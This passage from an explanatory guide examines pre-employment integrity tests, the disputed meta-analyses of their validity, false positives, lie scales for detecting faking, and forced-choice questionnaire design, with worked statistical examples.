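| I do dull tasks as carefully as interesting ones. | Personality-based | Disagree |
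| I often act first and think later. | Personality-based | Agree |
| My teachers would have called me a troublemaker. | Personality-based | Agree |

Integrity tests often cover more than theft. According to *Integrity Tests and Law*, the Reid Report, a long-established overt test, has sections on trustworthiness, past law-breaking, recent drug use and work history. Publishers of personality-based tests say these tests measure many things, from hostility to moral reasoning. In *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992) suspected that most of them really measure conscientiousness.

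### Why direct questions can work

Overt integrity tests ask applicants directly what they think of theft. OPM's *Integrity/Honesty Tests*, guidance from the US government's personnel office, warns that the right answer to such a question can be obvious. The tests are based on the idea that people who steal tend to think stealing is common and excusable, and don't realise how unusual their view is. Suppose an item asks how many employees in 100 steal from work. An honest applicant says 10. A thief who believes the answer is 70 says 40 because he knows a high number looks bad, but he still looks worse than the honest applicant.

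This works only if the thief doesn't know what an honest person would say. It doesn't help with questions about his own past, where he knows the best answer is "nothing". It can also count against honest people who have worked alongside thieves and know how common theft is. In the survey of employees mentioned earlier, 35% of retail staff reported some involvement in theft, so an applicant who put the figure at 35% would be about right.

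### Two meta-analyses with different answers

Ones and her colleagues pooled 665 correlations between integrity test scores and job performance or counterproductive behaviour. They contacted the publishers of all 43 tests an earlier review had listed as in use in the US, and many sent unpublished results. The journal version, *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993), became the standard evidence that the tests work.

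*The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) used stricter inclusion criteria and reported much lower validity estimates. It included 104 studies that met professional standards and related integrity scale scores to the behaviour of individual workers. Test publishers had written about half of these studies.

| Outcome | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
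|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, all measures | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, self-reported | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, from other sources | 0.32 | 0.15 (employee records), 0.11 (other people's reports) |

An employer needs to know how well applicants' test scores predict what they do once hired. For misconduct that someone other than the employee reported or recorded, Ones and colleagues put this validity at 0.39 for overt tests and 0.29 for personality-based ones. But for theft alone, it was only 0.13 for overt tests, and they had no figure for personality-based tests. If 100 of 200 employees steal and half the staff fail the test, a validity of 0.13 means that about 56 of the thieves fail and 44 pass. So even the more favourable meta-analysis offers little support to a shopkeeper who cares only about theft.

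Ones and colleagues thought 0.13 might be too low, because records of theft are so unreliable. But they calculated that even if the records were very poor, the true figure would be only about 0.20.

### Where the gap comes from

Within each meta-analysis, much of the variation in correlations comes from the use of self-reports to measure misconduct. When the same person takes the test and reports the misconduct, a candid person looks bad on both and a faker looks good on both, which raises the correlation. Among current employees, Ones and colleagues found a corrected correlation of 0.99 between overt tests and admissions of misconduct, which suggests that the two were practically the same measure. Employee records lower the correlation, because employers miss a lot of misconduct. These effects don't explain why the two meta-analyses disagree, since the gap between them is about as large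 for self-reports (0.16) as for records (0.17).

Statistical corrections explain some of it. Both teams corrected for errors in measuring the outcome, but only Ones and colleagues built into their main figures a correction for the narrower range of scores among people who already have the job. If *r* is the raw correlation with job performance, their two corrections amount to

r₁ = r / √0.54

r₂ = U × r₁ / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r₁²), where U = 1 / 0.81

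The 0.54 is the average reliability of the performance measures, and the 0.81 is the average spread of scores in the studies as a fraction of the spread among applicants. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a raw correlation of 0.12, which these formulas would raise to 0.20 instead of 0.15. That closes only about a quarter of the gap between 0.15 and 0.34. Most of the gap was already present in the raw correlations, because the one in the older data was about 0.21.

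The remaining possible explanation is who ran the studies. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a corrected validity for job performance of 0.27 in publishers' studies and 0.12 in other studies. Undoing the correction proportionally lowers 0.27 to about 0.22, almost the same as the raw 0.21 in the older data. OTA reported in 1990 that people working for test publishers had done most of the research up to then. The older meta-analysis may therefore have found higher validity largely because it relied on publishers' studies, though the similarity between two averages doesn't prove it.

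It also doesn't show that publishers were biased. They may have held back disappointing results, but they may also have been better at using their own tests. Ones and colleagues found that unpublished studies gave nearly the same results as published ones. This is only partly reassuring, because publishers were also responsible for much of the published work.

The 2012 meta-analysis led to a sharp exchange. In *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012) objected that the meta-analysis covered only part of the evidence and counted some scales that weren't integrity tests. In *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012) rejected the suggestion that publishers produce biased research and criticized the meta-analysis for leaving out laboratory experiments and studies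 of whole workplaces.

Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*, replied that only about 30% of the older studies they could obtain met their standards. Some types of study they excluded also gave suspiciously good results. For example, studies that used the polygraph to decide who was dishonest had corrected validities as high as 0.80.

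Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, compared the two meta-analyses' results for studies that tested applicants, followed them over time and didn't rely on self-reports. They thought neither the exclusions nor the corrections were likely to explain the gap. They couldn't establish what caused it because neither team had documented every result it used.

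### Estimates since 2020

More recently, Sackett and colleagues have questioned the corrections. HumRRO, an American personnel research organisation, explains their argument in the article *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*. Researchers often use studies that follow applicants to estimate how much hiring narrows the range of scores, then apply that estimate to studies of existing staff, where it may not fit. Ones and colleagues used one set of range figures for both kinds of study. Without the range correction, their validity estimate of 0.34 for job performance would be about 0.28.

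*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023) adds that employers should consider how much validity varies, not only its average. This matters a lot for integrity tests, because their validity for predicting counterproductive behaviour averaged 0.47 in the older meta-analysis but was estimated to be below 0.05 in one setting out of ten. In a reply, *Rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic*, specialists in hiring for police and fire services doubted that some of the newer estimates apply to their field.

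The choice of validity estimate for an integrity test makes a big difference to an employer who already uses an ability test. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The validity and utility of selection methods in personnel psychology*, gave a validity of 0.65 for the two tests combined. If two tests are unrelated, their combined validity is √(a² + b²), where *a* and *b* are their separate validities. With 0.51 for the ability test and 0.41 for the integrity test, the combined validity is 0.65. With 0.15 for the integrity test, it is 0.53, so the integrity test adds almost nothing to the prediction of job performance. It may still be worth buying to reduce misconduct.

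### Coaching and faking

People can fake both overt and personality-based integrity tests when told to. Alliger, Lilienfeld and Mitchell (1996), in *The Susceptibility of Overt and Covert Integrity Tests to Coaching and Faking*, also studied coaching. (The "covert" tests in their title are personality-based questionnaires, not stings.) Everyone in their experiment took one test of each kind. Some answered without coaching or instructions to fake, some tried to fake good, and others were coached for the overt test, the personality-based test or both. Coaches gave them simple rules for answering and advice on avoiding high scores on the scales meant to catch fakers. The experiment gave strong evidence that people can be coached to do well on the overt test.

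This fits the reasoning behind overt tests. A thief trying to fake has to guess how an honest person thinks, but a coach can tell him to say that hardly anyone steals and that those who do should be fired. However, in a later experiment with both kinds of test, coached people got no better integrity scores than people who were only told to fake. Coaching did help them give fewer of the answers that expose a faker.

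Ones and colleagues pointed out that the job applicants in their data had a strong reason to fake, yet their scores still predicted misconduct. An employer whose applicants share tips on how to answer has less reason to be confident, because widely known advice could make old validity figures useless.

### Honest people who fail

OTA's 1990 report is best known for its warning about false positives. It includes five similar studies, all run by test publishers, one of which is the study of 3,790 new hires discussed earlier. The table shows how many people the employers caught stealing or doing something similar.

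| People hired | Share who failed | Caught, of those who failed | Caught, of those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 479 | 50% | 6.7% | 0.4% |
| 3,790 | 59% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| 527 | 67% | 7.9% | 2.9% |
| 61 | 18% | 27.3% | 6.0% |
| 801 | 41% | 3.3% | 2.1% |

Together, the employers caught 168 people, 133 of whom had failed the test. Rejecting everyone who failed would have kept out 79% of the people they caught, but also 3,019 people they never caught doing anything.

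Nobody knows how many of those 3,019 were really honest, and such records can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 people take a test and 200 of them are thieves. The test fails 120 of the thieves and 240 of the honest people. The employer hires everyone and catches one thief in ten, regardless of score. Of the 360 who failed, 348 have clean records, so 97% of them seem to have been failed wrongly, when the true figure is 67%. The correlation between failing and stealing is 0.25, but in the employer's records the correlation between failing and being caught is only 0.07.

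Ones and colleagues also replied that employers usually have more applicants than jobs, so they have to turn some honest people away whatever they do. If the employer in the example has 640 jobs and picks people at random, it rejects 288 honest applicants on average and hires 128 thieves. If it uses the test, it rejects 240 honest applicants and hires 80 thieves. The test is therefore better for honest applicants as a group, but the argument fails if the employer has trouble filling its jobs. With 1,000 vacancies, using the test would keep 240 honest people out of jobs they would otherwise have got.

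OTA also worried about what happens to those 240 people next. If one interviewer misjudges someone, the next may not, but a reliable test can keep failing the same honest person at one employer after another. Being labelled dishonest is also worse than being told you're bad at arithmetic, because no employer wants dishonest staff.

### Questions for the publisher

The general checks on validity figures apply here too. A buyer should also ask some questions that are specific to integrity tests:

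- How well do applicants' scores predict misconduct that someone else later recorded, before any corrections? The publisher should give separate figures for theft and for broader misconduct. A figure far above 0.15 needs explaining, and a correlation with admissions or polygraph results doesn't answer the question.
- Has anyone without a financial interest in the test studied it?
- How many people passed and failed in each study, and how many in each group were caught? A buyer can use these counts to make a table like the one above.
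- What share of applicants will fail, and who chose the pass mark? OTA found failure rates of 30% to 60%. An employer who can't turn away that many people needs a different pass mark or a different test.
- Will we get actual scores, or only "recommended" and "not acceptable"? A bare verdict hides the difference between someone who just missed the pass mark and someone who did very badly.
- If you say the test reduces losses, what were you comparing? In one study that OTA described, losses fell most in the first two months after a company switched from polygraphs to a written test. Most of the staff had been there before the switch, so better hiring probably wasn't the reason.
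- What happens to scores when people have been coached or take the test again, and how often do you replace the questions?
- Do pass rates differ between ethnic groups or between men and women? Publishers' research has generally found little difference, but OTA wanted more evidence.
- Who keeps the answers, and does local law limit how we can use them? Rhode Island, for example, doesn't allow an integrity test to be the primary basis for an employment decision.

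## Detecting fakers with lie scales

A lie scale asks about small faults that nearly everyone has and counts how many of them a person denies. People score much higher when researchers tell them to fake. But people who really are conscientious and even-tempered also tend to score higher than others, so a tester can't tell whether a high scorer is lying or unusually good. This is probably why lie scales have generally failed to make personality tests more accurate.

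### How the scales work

The L (lie) scale is part of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a true-or-false questionnaire about personality and mental health. In the MMPI-2, a later edition, the scale has 15 of the 567 items. *Use of mouse-tracking software to detect faking-good behavior on personality questionnaires* gives the example "I do not always tell the truth". Most people answering honestly would say "true", so anyone who answers "false" gets a point. "False" is also the flattering answer to most of the other items on the scale.

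The tester then compares the total with other people's, on a scale where the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10. *Clinical Consultation in the Workplace* treats scores above 64 as significant, which is about one and a half standard deviations above average. It used a newer version of the MMPI, in which the L scale has the gentler and more accurate name "Uncommon Virtues". A high score suggests how someone approached this one questionnaire, not how much they lie in everyday life.

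Crowne and Marlowe (1960), in *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*, wanted a scale that didn't depend on psychiatric symptoms. An earlier scale by Edwards used MMPI items about symptoms such as disturbed sleep. Most students sleep well enough, so a student who denies sleeping badly may be telling the truth rather than hiding something. Crowne and Marlowe looked instead for behaviour that people approve of but rarely manage. They asked ten judges to rate 50 items, tried out the 47 on which at least nine agreed, and kept the 33 that best distinguished students with high totals from those with low ones.

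Psychologists also often use Paulhus's Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, in which people rate how strongly they agree with 40 statements. Half the statements are meant to measure impression management (deliberate faking) and half self-deception. The table shows items from all three scales.

| Item | Scale | Answer that raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| I do not always tell the truth. | MMPI L scale | False |
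| I have never intensely disliked anyone. | Marlowe-Crowne | True |
| I like to gossip at times. | Marlowe-Crowne | False |
| I always declare everything at customs. | Paulhus, impression management | Agree |
| I don't care to know what other people really think of me. | Paulhus, self-deception | Agree |

Flattering answers are more common than the theory suggests. The 120 students who took the final version of the Marlowe-Crowne scale had no job at stake, yet they averaged 13.7 points out of 33, giving the supposedly improbable answer about four times in ten. Their scores roughly followed a bell curve, with no gap between ordinary people and suspiciously good ones, so any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

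Testers use lie-scale scores in three ways. Some discard the whole questionnaire of anyone who scores above a cut-off. Others correct the rest of the person's scores, for example by lowering the conscientiousness score of someone with a high lie score. The mildest approach is to treat a high lie score as a warning and look for other evidence before relying on the person's answers.

Either answer to a lie-scale item can count against an applicant. *Why it is impossible to give the right response* (Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott, 2022) describes a hypothetical applicant who has to respond to "I never cover up my mistakes". If she agrees, the recruiter takes her for a liar and discounts the rest of her answers. If she disagrees, she admits that she covers up mistakes.

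### Evidence that faking raises the scores

In *Can faking be measured with dedicated validity scales?*, Guenole, Brown and Lim asked 516 people to complete Paulhus's inventory twice, once honestly and once as if they were trying to get a job they really wanted. Average scores were higher in the faking condition, by about 1.3 standard deviations for impression management and 1.2 for self-deception. These averages include roughly 31% of participants who seem to have ignored the instruction to fake and gave much the same answers both times. Among the rest, both scores rose by more than two standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average faker in this group outscores about 99% of honest people on impression management.

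The rise in self-deception scores is a problem for the theory behind the inventory. The self-deception items are supposed to measure flattering beliefs that people sincerely hold, but the participants raised their scores on them deliberately. Among those who followed the instruction, the correlation between impression management and self-deception was 0.27 when they answered honestly and 0.79 when they faked. The inventory is therefore poor at separating lying from self-deception in the people a tester is trying to catch.

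Researchers disagree about which scale best identifies people who have been told to fake. *Are social desirability scales desirable?* (Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott, 2021) cites work by Lambert and colleagues in which the Marlowe-Crowne scale did better than Paulhus's inventory, and work by Bensch and colleagues in which only Paulhus's inventory could detect faking.

*Detecting underreport in real-world assessment contexts* compared the MMPI-2 scores of 1,438 people from community, organisational and clinical settings. The organisational group had the highest rate of suspiciously flattering results. A cut-off that combined the L scale with two subtler MMPI scales best distinguished the groups. But this doesn't show how often the cut-off classified individuals correctly, because nobody knew for certain which people had faked.

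*Substance and style in socially desirable responding* (2007) followed two groups of army officer trainees, totalling 119 people, who took Paulhus-style scales when they applied and again three years later. They generally scored higher as applicants, as expected if applicants fake. But those who scored high as applicants also tended to score high three years later, when they were already in the programme. Either a stable habit of self-flattery or a stable good character could explain this.

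### The objection that the scales measure virtue

One Marlowe-Crowne item asks whether you would probably slip into a cinema without paying if you were sure nobody would see you. Answering "false" adds a point. A liar would answer "false", but so would an honest person who really would pay. Psychologists therefore dispute whether high scores reflect style (a tendency to give flattering answers) or substance (real differences in character).

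To settle it, researchers need information that doesn't come from the person's own answers. McCrae and Costa (1983), in *Social desirability scales*, compared 215 adults' descriptions of their own neuroticism, extraversion and openness with ratings by their spouses. If people with high lie scores were exaggerating, correcting for those scores should have brought the self-descriptions closer to the spouses' ratings. Correcting with the Marlowe-Crowne scale and another lie scale made the agreement worse in most cases. The lie scales seemed to be measuring real traits, especially how calm or neurotic someone was.

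These adults had little reason to fake, though, and a correction is likely to do harm when there is little faking to correct. It might work better on eager applicants. Spouses may also share each other's flattering views.

Connelly and Chang (2016), in *A Meta‐Analytic Multitrait Multirater Separation of Substance and Style*, examined both sides of the dispute by pooling studies in which people rated their own personality and others rated them too. If a woman and her colleagues all describe her as careful, she probably is. Anything that appears only in her own ratings is more likely to include exaggeration. Connelly and Chang found that the part unique to self-ratings went with worse performance, and that lie scales picked up some of it. But conscientiousness, emotional stability and agreeableness influenced lie scores even more strongly. An employer who marks down people with high lie scores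 is therefore partly penalizing traits that most employers want.

Lanz and colleagues objected that friends and relatives also tend to exaggerate someone's good points, and may be poor judges of honesty. Their own meta-analysis compared lie scores with behaviour in economic games, using 41 samples and 8,980 people. In one such game, the dictator game, a player gets some money and decides how much to give to another player. Lanz and colleagues reasoned that high scorers should be less generous if the scales measure exaggeration, and more generous if they measure virtue. The correlation was only 0.04. At that level, about 51 of every 100 people with above-average lie scores would be more generous than average, compared with 50 if there were no relationship.

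They concluded that the scales measure a mixture of style and substance, and that nobody should use them. The result doesn't quite prove this. Exaggeration is a gap between what people say and what they do, and someone can exaggerate without being less generous than average. A scale that measured only exaggeration might therefore also have about zero correlation with generosity. The data did show a small sign of exaggeration. The correlation was 0.07 when the money was imaginary and 0.02 when it was real, so high scorers were slightly more generous when it cost them nothing.

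Cheating experiments are closer to what an employer wants to know. Lanz and colleagues cite one by Zettler and colleagues (2015) in which people with higher impression management scores cheated less. Müller and Moshagen (2019) also found that high scorers were less likely to cheat, even though they overstated their generosity more than others did in a dictator game played with both imaginary and real money. An employer who rejects high scorers to reduce theft could be turning away some of the people least likely to steal. This may not hold for job applicants, because more of the high scorers in that group will be faking.

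### Why correcting scores doesn't raise validity

Suppose an employer has each applicant's conscientiousness score, X, and lie-scale score, L. A common way to correct X is to calculate

X − bL

where b is the average rise in X for each extra point of L. This removes everything the two scores have in common, including real conscientiousness if conscientious people have fewer faults to admit.

In the earlier example, 30 of 100 applicants raised their scores by one standard deviation, which lowered the test's validity from 0.20 to 0.18. The table shows the validity after correction with four imaginary lie scales. It assumes, as before, that fakers are as conscientious as everyone else and that faking itself doesn't affect how well they do the job.

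| Lie scale's correlation with faking | Lie scale's correlation with true conscientiousness | Validity of the corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | No correction | 0.182 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.186 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.181 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.172 |

Even a perfect measure of faking would raise validity by only about 0.02. A scale that tracks faking fairly well and conscientiousness only a little slightly lowers validity. True conscientiousness accounts for most of the differences between applicants' scores, and faking for much less, so even a weak link with conscientiousness is enough to cancel out the benefit.

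Correction helps more if fakers do the job worse than equally conscientious honest people. If their performance is half a standard deviation lower, correcting with the scale that has correlations of 0.5 and 0.2 would raise validity from about 0.09 to 0.13. Connelly and Chang's finding that the self-report part correlates with worse performance makes this more plausible. But they also report that lie scales have generally failed to improve the validity of personality tests, so employers shouldn't count on the benefit.

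Guenole and colleagues are more optimistic about lie scales than most of these researchers. They think Paulhus's inventory can measure how much people fake, but they still advise against using it to correct other scores. In their experiment, people's faked scores still had a correlation of 0.17 with their honest ones, so a correction would remove some information about their real personalities along with the faking.

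### Flagging 1,000 applicants

Discarding questionnaires has a different drawback. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 300 of them fake. The employer uses a lie scale that flags 60% of the fakers and 20% of the honest applicants. Those rates are what we would expect if scores followed a bell curve in each group and fakers scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher on average.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
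|---|---|---|---|
| Fakers | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Honest applicants | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

The scale flags 320 people, and 140 of them (44%) are honest. If the employer rejects everyone flagged, the share of fakers among the remaining applicants falls from 30% to 18%, but the employer also rejects one in five of the honest applicants.

Those 140 flagged honest applicants may also be more conscientious than honest applicants in general. If lie scores have a correlation of 0.3 with true conscientiousness among honest applicants, the difference is about 0.4 standard deviations.

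A higher cut-off would flag fewer honest people but miss more fakers. At a false positive rate of 5%, the same scale would flag 35 honest applicants and catch 87 of the 300 fakers.

The results also depend on how many people fake. Estimates for real applicants range from about 5% to 50%. With the original cut-off, if only 50 of the 1,000 fake, the scale flags 220 people and 86% of them are honest. If 500 fake, it flags 400 and 25% of them are honest.

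Lie scales may be more useful for judging a whole group, as Guenole and colleagues suggest. If the employer really knows the sensitivity and the false positive rate, it can estimate the share of fakers from the share of people flagged:

(0.32 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.30

This works without identifying anyone. But the two rates usually come from experiments in which people were told to fake, and the rates may be different for real applicants.

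Using the score as a warning is easier to defend than using it to reject people. If the employer can check 320 applicants more closely, it will reach 180 fakers by checking those who were flagged, compared with about 96 if it picks people at random. Guenole and colleagues recommend checking whether a flagged person's self-description matches other assessments and what other people say about them. This gives an honest applicant who was flagged a chance to clear herself, provided that the employer hasn't already decided she is lying.

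### Other signs of faking

Psychologists have tried to detect faking reliably for more than a century. According to *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring* (Röhner, Thoss and Uziel, 2023), every procedure so far misclassifies some people, and none has become widely accepted.

One alternative to a lie scale is to ask people whether they are familiar with a list of things, some of which don't exist. Suppose a list contains 40 real technical terms and 10 invented ones. One applicant claims to know 30 real terms and one invented one, while another claims to know 38 real terms and seven invented ones. The second may know more, but he is also much more willing to claim knowledge he can't have. This method avoids the main problem with lie scales, because nobody can truthfully claim to know a term that the tester made up.

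But someone who claims to know an invented term may not be lying. The term may resemble a real one, or the person may have a vague feeling of having seen it before. In one small preregistered experiment, appealing to people's honesty and wording the questions more forgivingly had no significant effect on how often they claimed to know English words that don't exist. Such appeals may be too weak to stop people lying, or many of the false claims may have been sincere. Either way, the method measures exaggerated knowledge, and someone who pretends to know a technical term won't necessarily steal. Applicants can also beat the test easily once they have heard that some of the items are fake.

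Another approach is to look for unusual patterns in the answers to an ordinary questionnaire. People don't fake every item equally, so two applicants may reach the same total with different answers. In the experiment by Guenole and colleagues, people chose the most extreme options more often when they faked. Röhner and colleagues report that some studies have used machine learning to pick out faked questionnaires with high accuracy. But the programs learn from examples that researchers usually get by telling volunteers to fake. Real applicants may fake less or in other ways, and there is rarely a reliable record of which ones faked.

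People also differ in how they fake. Röhner and colleagues reanalysed data from 260 people who had faked an extraversion questionnaire, and found that people who habitually adapt their behaviour to their audience faked differently from people who don't. A program trained on one kind of faker could therefore miss another. The researchers mostly couldn't tell people's scores on an impression management scale from how they faked. The exception was faking high extraversion, where only one of the two statistical methods found a link. This gives little support to the idea that high scorers on such scales are a distinct type of faker.

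Computers can also record how long someone takes over each question. In theory, faking could slow people down if they first recall the truth and then think of a better answer, or speed them up if they simply describe an ideal employee without searching their memory. Roma, Verrocchio and colleagues (2018), in *Could Time Detect a Faking-Good Attitude?*, describe the research on response times and faking as contradictory. Some researchers have since combined response times with MMPI scores in machine-learning models, as in *Introducing Machine Learning to Detect Personality Faking-Good in a Male Sample*. An employer considering such a system should ask whether it has been tested on real applicants and how many honest people it flagged, since slow readers and people answering in a second language also take longer.

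## Making questionnaires harder to fake with forced choice and warnings

Because nobody can reliably identify fakers after a test, some test designers try to prevent faking. On an ordinary rating scale, applicants can strongly agree with every flattering statement. A forced-choice questionnaire makes them choose between statements that look equally good, so they can't claim every virtue. In direct comparisons, faking raises scores about 40% less on forced-choice questionnaires than on rating scales. But forced-choice answers are harder to turn into fair scores, and they probably predict job performance only slightly better. A warning against faking is simpler, but applicants can ignore it.

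### Building a forced-choice block

A forced-choice questionnaire consists of blocks, which are small groups of statements about different traits. Suppose a company is hiring stockroom staff and wants to measure the Big Five traits. The designer writes several statements for each trait, then asks people who know the job to rate, from 1 to 9, how good each statement would make an applicant look. The table shows four invented statements.

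| Statement | Trait | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| I check my work before I hand it over. | Conscientiousness | 7.8 |
| I stay calm when a delivery goes wrong. | Emotional stability | 7.7 |
| I am patient with people who need help. | Agreeableness | 7.6 |
| I like meeting new people. | Extraversion | 5.2 |

The first three have similar ratings, so they can form a block. Adding the fourth wouldn't help, because anyone trying to impress the company would rank it last. The ratings have to be for this job, since "I like meeting new people" might be the best answer for a sales job.

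Applicants then mark the statement most like them and the one least like them. The simplest scoring gives two points to the trait they put first, one to the middle trait and none to the last. The designer builds more blocks with different combinations of traits and adds up each trait's points across the blocks.

### Why simple scoring can't compare people

Each block is worth three points in total, however the applicant answers. After 20 blocks everyone has 60 points, and applicants differ only in how their points are divided among the five traits. Psychologists use the term "ipsative" for scores that have the same total for everyone.

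An applicant who is well above average on all five traits can get the same scores as one who is well below average on all of them. If both are more conscientious than calm, more calm than patient, and so on in the same order, they will make the same choices. The scores show which of a person's traits is strongest, but the employer wants to know which applicant is more conscientious.

The fixed total also distorts the correlations between traits. If the scores on *k* scales always add up to the same number, the variance of their sum is zero. If each scale has variance σ² and the average correlation between two scales is r, then

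kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ² = 0

r = −1 / (k − 1)

With five scales, the average correlation is −0.25, even if the real traits are unrelated or tend to go together. With two scales it is −1, because every point gained on one is lost on the other. Validity also suffers. If the five scales have equal variances, their correlations with job performance must add up to zero, so a validity of 0.20 for conscientiousness means the other four must average −0.05.

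### Recovering each person's level

Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares published a remedy in 2011, called Thurstonian item response theory after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Their model assumes that each statement has a certain appeal to each person, which nobody can observe directly. The appeal depends partly on the person's level of the trait and partly on chance, and the person chooses whichever statement appeals more. If statement 1 measures trait A and statement 2 measures trait B, the probability of choosing statement 1 is

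P = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂ + λ₁a − λ₂b) / √(ψ₁ + ψ₂) )

- *a* and *b* are the person's levels of traits A and B, in standard deviations above the average.
- μ₁ and μ₂ are the average appeal of each statement.
- λ₁ and λ₂, the loadings, are how much each statement's appeal rises when the person's level of its trait is one standard deviation higher.
- ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the variances of the chance part of each statement's appeal.
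- Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve, so that 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%.

Suppose the two statements have the same average appeal, both loadings are 0.8 and both chance variances are 0.36. Someone who is one standard deviation above average in conscientiousness and average in agreeableness will choose the conscientious statement with probability Φ(0.8 / √0.72), or about 83%. A computer estimates a person's traits from choices like this by finding the trait levels that make their whole set of answers most likely.

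This works well only if the blocks contain enough information about how high or low a person is overall. The table compares someone one standard deviation above average on both traits with someone one standard deviation below on both. It again assumes equal average appeal, and a chance variance for each statement of one minus its squared loading.

| Loadings of the two statements | High on both: chance of choosing statement 1 | Low on both: chance of choosing statement 1 |
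|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.8 and −0.8 | 97% | 3% |

Answers to the first pair don't distinguish these two people at all. Answers to the third distinguish them very well, because its second statement has a negative loading ("I lose patience with people who need help"). But the third pair is also the easiest to fake, since an impatient applicant can see which answer looks better. The designer therefore has to trade accurate scores against resistance to faking. *Mix-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures?* concluded that a questionnaire can balance the two adequately. It also gives designers a seven-step procedure based on autoFC, a software package for building the blocks.

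Measuring many traits also helps. In simulations from 2019, questionnaires that measured five traits and had no negative statements gave scores too inaccurate for comparing people, while those that measured 30 traits did well.

More sophisticated scoring hasn't clearly improved predictions. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares reported in 2013 that their item response scoring raised validity by an average of 0.09 over simple scoring. But when Fisher and colleagues (2019) pooled 11 small samples, simple scoring had a validity of 0.38 and item response scoring had none. The samples totaled only 611 people, so neither figure is precise, but employers shouldn't assume that a more sophisticated score is more useful.

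### How much the format reduces faking

Cao and Drasgow (2019), in *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, pooled studies that compared forced-choice scores in high-stakes and low-stakes settings. Scores were higher by an average of only 0.06 standard deviations when more was at stake. This small difference may partly reflect the scoring method. With ipsative scoring, gaining a point on one trait means losing one on another, so the average score across traits can't rise however much people fake. That average doesn't show whether applicants can raise their scores on the traits the job calls for, which is what matters to an employer.

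People can still fake forced-choice questionnaires to some extent. Cao and Drasgow found more score inflation on traits that were highly relevant to the job than on other traits. Matching statements for general desirability doesn't stop applicants from guessing which trait the employer values more. A stockroom applicant who has to choose between being careful and being patient can guess that the company cares more about careful staff. Inflation was lower when the statements were matched for desirability and when the scoring allowed comparisons between people. It was also lower when people picked one statement per block (0.05) than when they marked the most and least accurate ones (0.37).

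Much of this evidence comes from the US military. More than 120,000 of the people in the meta-analysis came from a single study, also led by Drasgow. It examined the Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System (TAPAS), a computerised forced-choice test that the US Army gives to applicants. Scores hardly differed between people who took TAPAS for research and people who took it for selection. But Trent and colleagues (2020) pointed out that nobody had told the research group that their answers wouldn't count. People in that group took TAPAS alongside tests that did count, so they probably tried to look good too. The study of rejected applicants who reapplied for a job had the same weakness.

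This objection to Cao and Drasgow's work appears in a 2021 meta-analysis of 82 samples, along with the claim that they misclassified some questionnaires. The meta-analysis separated ipsative questionnaires from quasi-ipsative ones, in which totals can differ between people and a gain on one trait doesn't necessarily lower the others. Including statements that earn no points is one way to make a questionnaire quasi-ipsative, because someone who often chooses them gets a lower total.

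The researchers concluded that quasi-ipsative questionnaires resist faking better than ipsative ones. In their summary, they highlight conscientiousness scores, which faking raised by 0.49 standard deviations on quasi-ipsative questionnaires and by 1.27 on ipsative ones. But those figures come only from experiments in which the same people answered once honestly and once faking. The table also includes the other main types of study, with the number of people in brackets.

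| Type of study | Rise in conscientiousness, ipsative | Rise in conscientiousness, quasi-ipsative |
|---|---|---|
| Same people answer honestly and fake | 1.27 (366) | 0.49 (3,332) |
| Different people answer honestly and fake | 0.20 (588) | 0.64 (5,214) |
| Real applicants | 0.15 (912) | 0.43 (93,840) |

The results in the second and third rows go in the opposite direction. The evidence for the advantage of quasi-ipsative questionnaires therefore comes from six small experiments. Employers have better reasons to prefer these questionnaires, mainly that they can use the scores to compare people.

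The figure of 0.43 for real applicants is almost the same as the gap of 0.45 that Birkeland and colleagues found on personality questionnaires, most of which used ordinary ratings. Because the two figures come from different jobs and tests, their similarity doesn't show that forced choice fails to reduce faking on the trait employers most want. Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field*, avoided this problem by including only studies that used matched versions of both formats.

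| | Forced choice | Rating scales |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise when people fake | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Rise on traits desirable in the setting | 0.61 | 0.99 |

On the traits worth faking, the average faker outscores about 73% of honest people on forced-choice questionnaires, compared with 84% on rating scales. This difference is the best evidence that forced choice reduces faking.

### Whether less faking means better predictions

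Speer and colleagues found that the two formats had similar validity overall, but forced choice predicted better when people were faking. The advantage may be modest, because faking lowered validity only from 0.20 to 0.18 in the earlier example with 100 applicants. If forced choice limits each faker's rise in score to 0.6 standard deviations, validity is 0.19. A small increase in random error, enough to cut validity by 5%, would cancel that gain.

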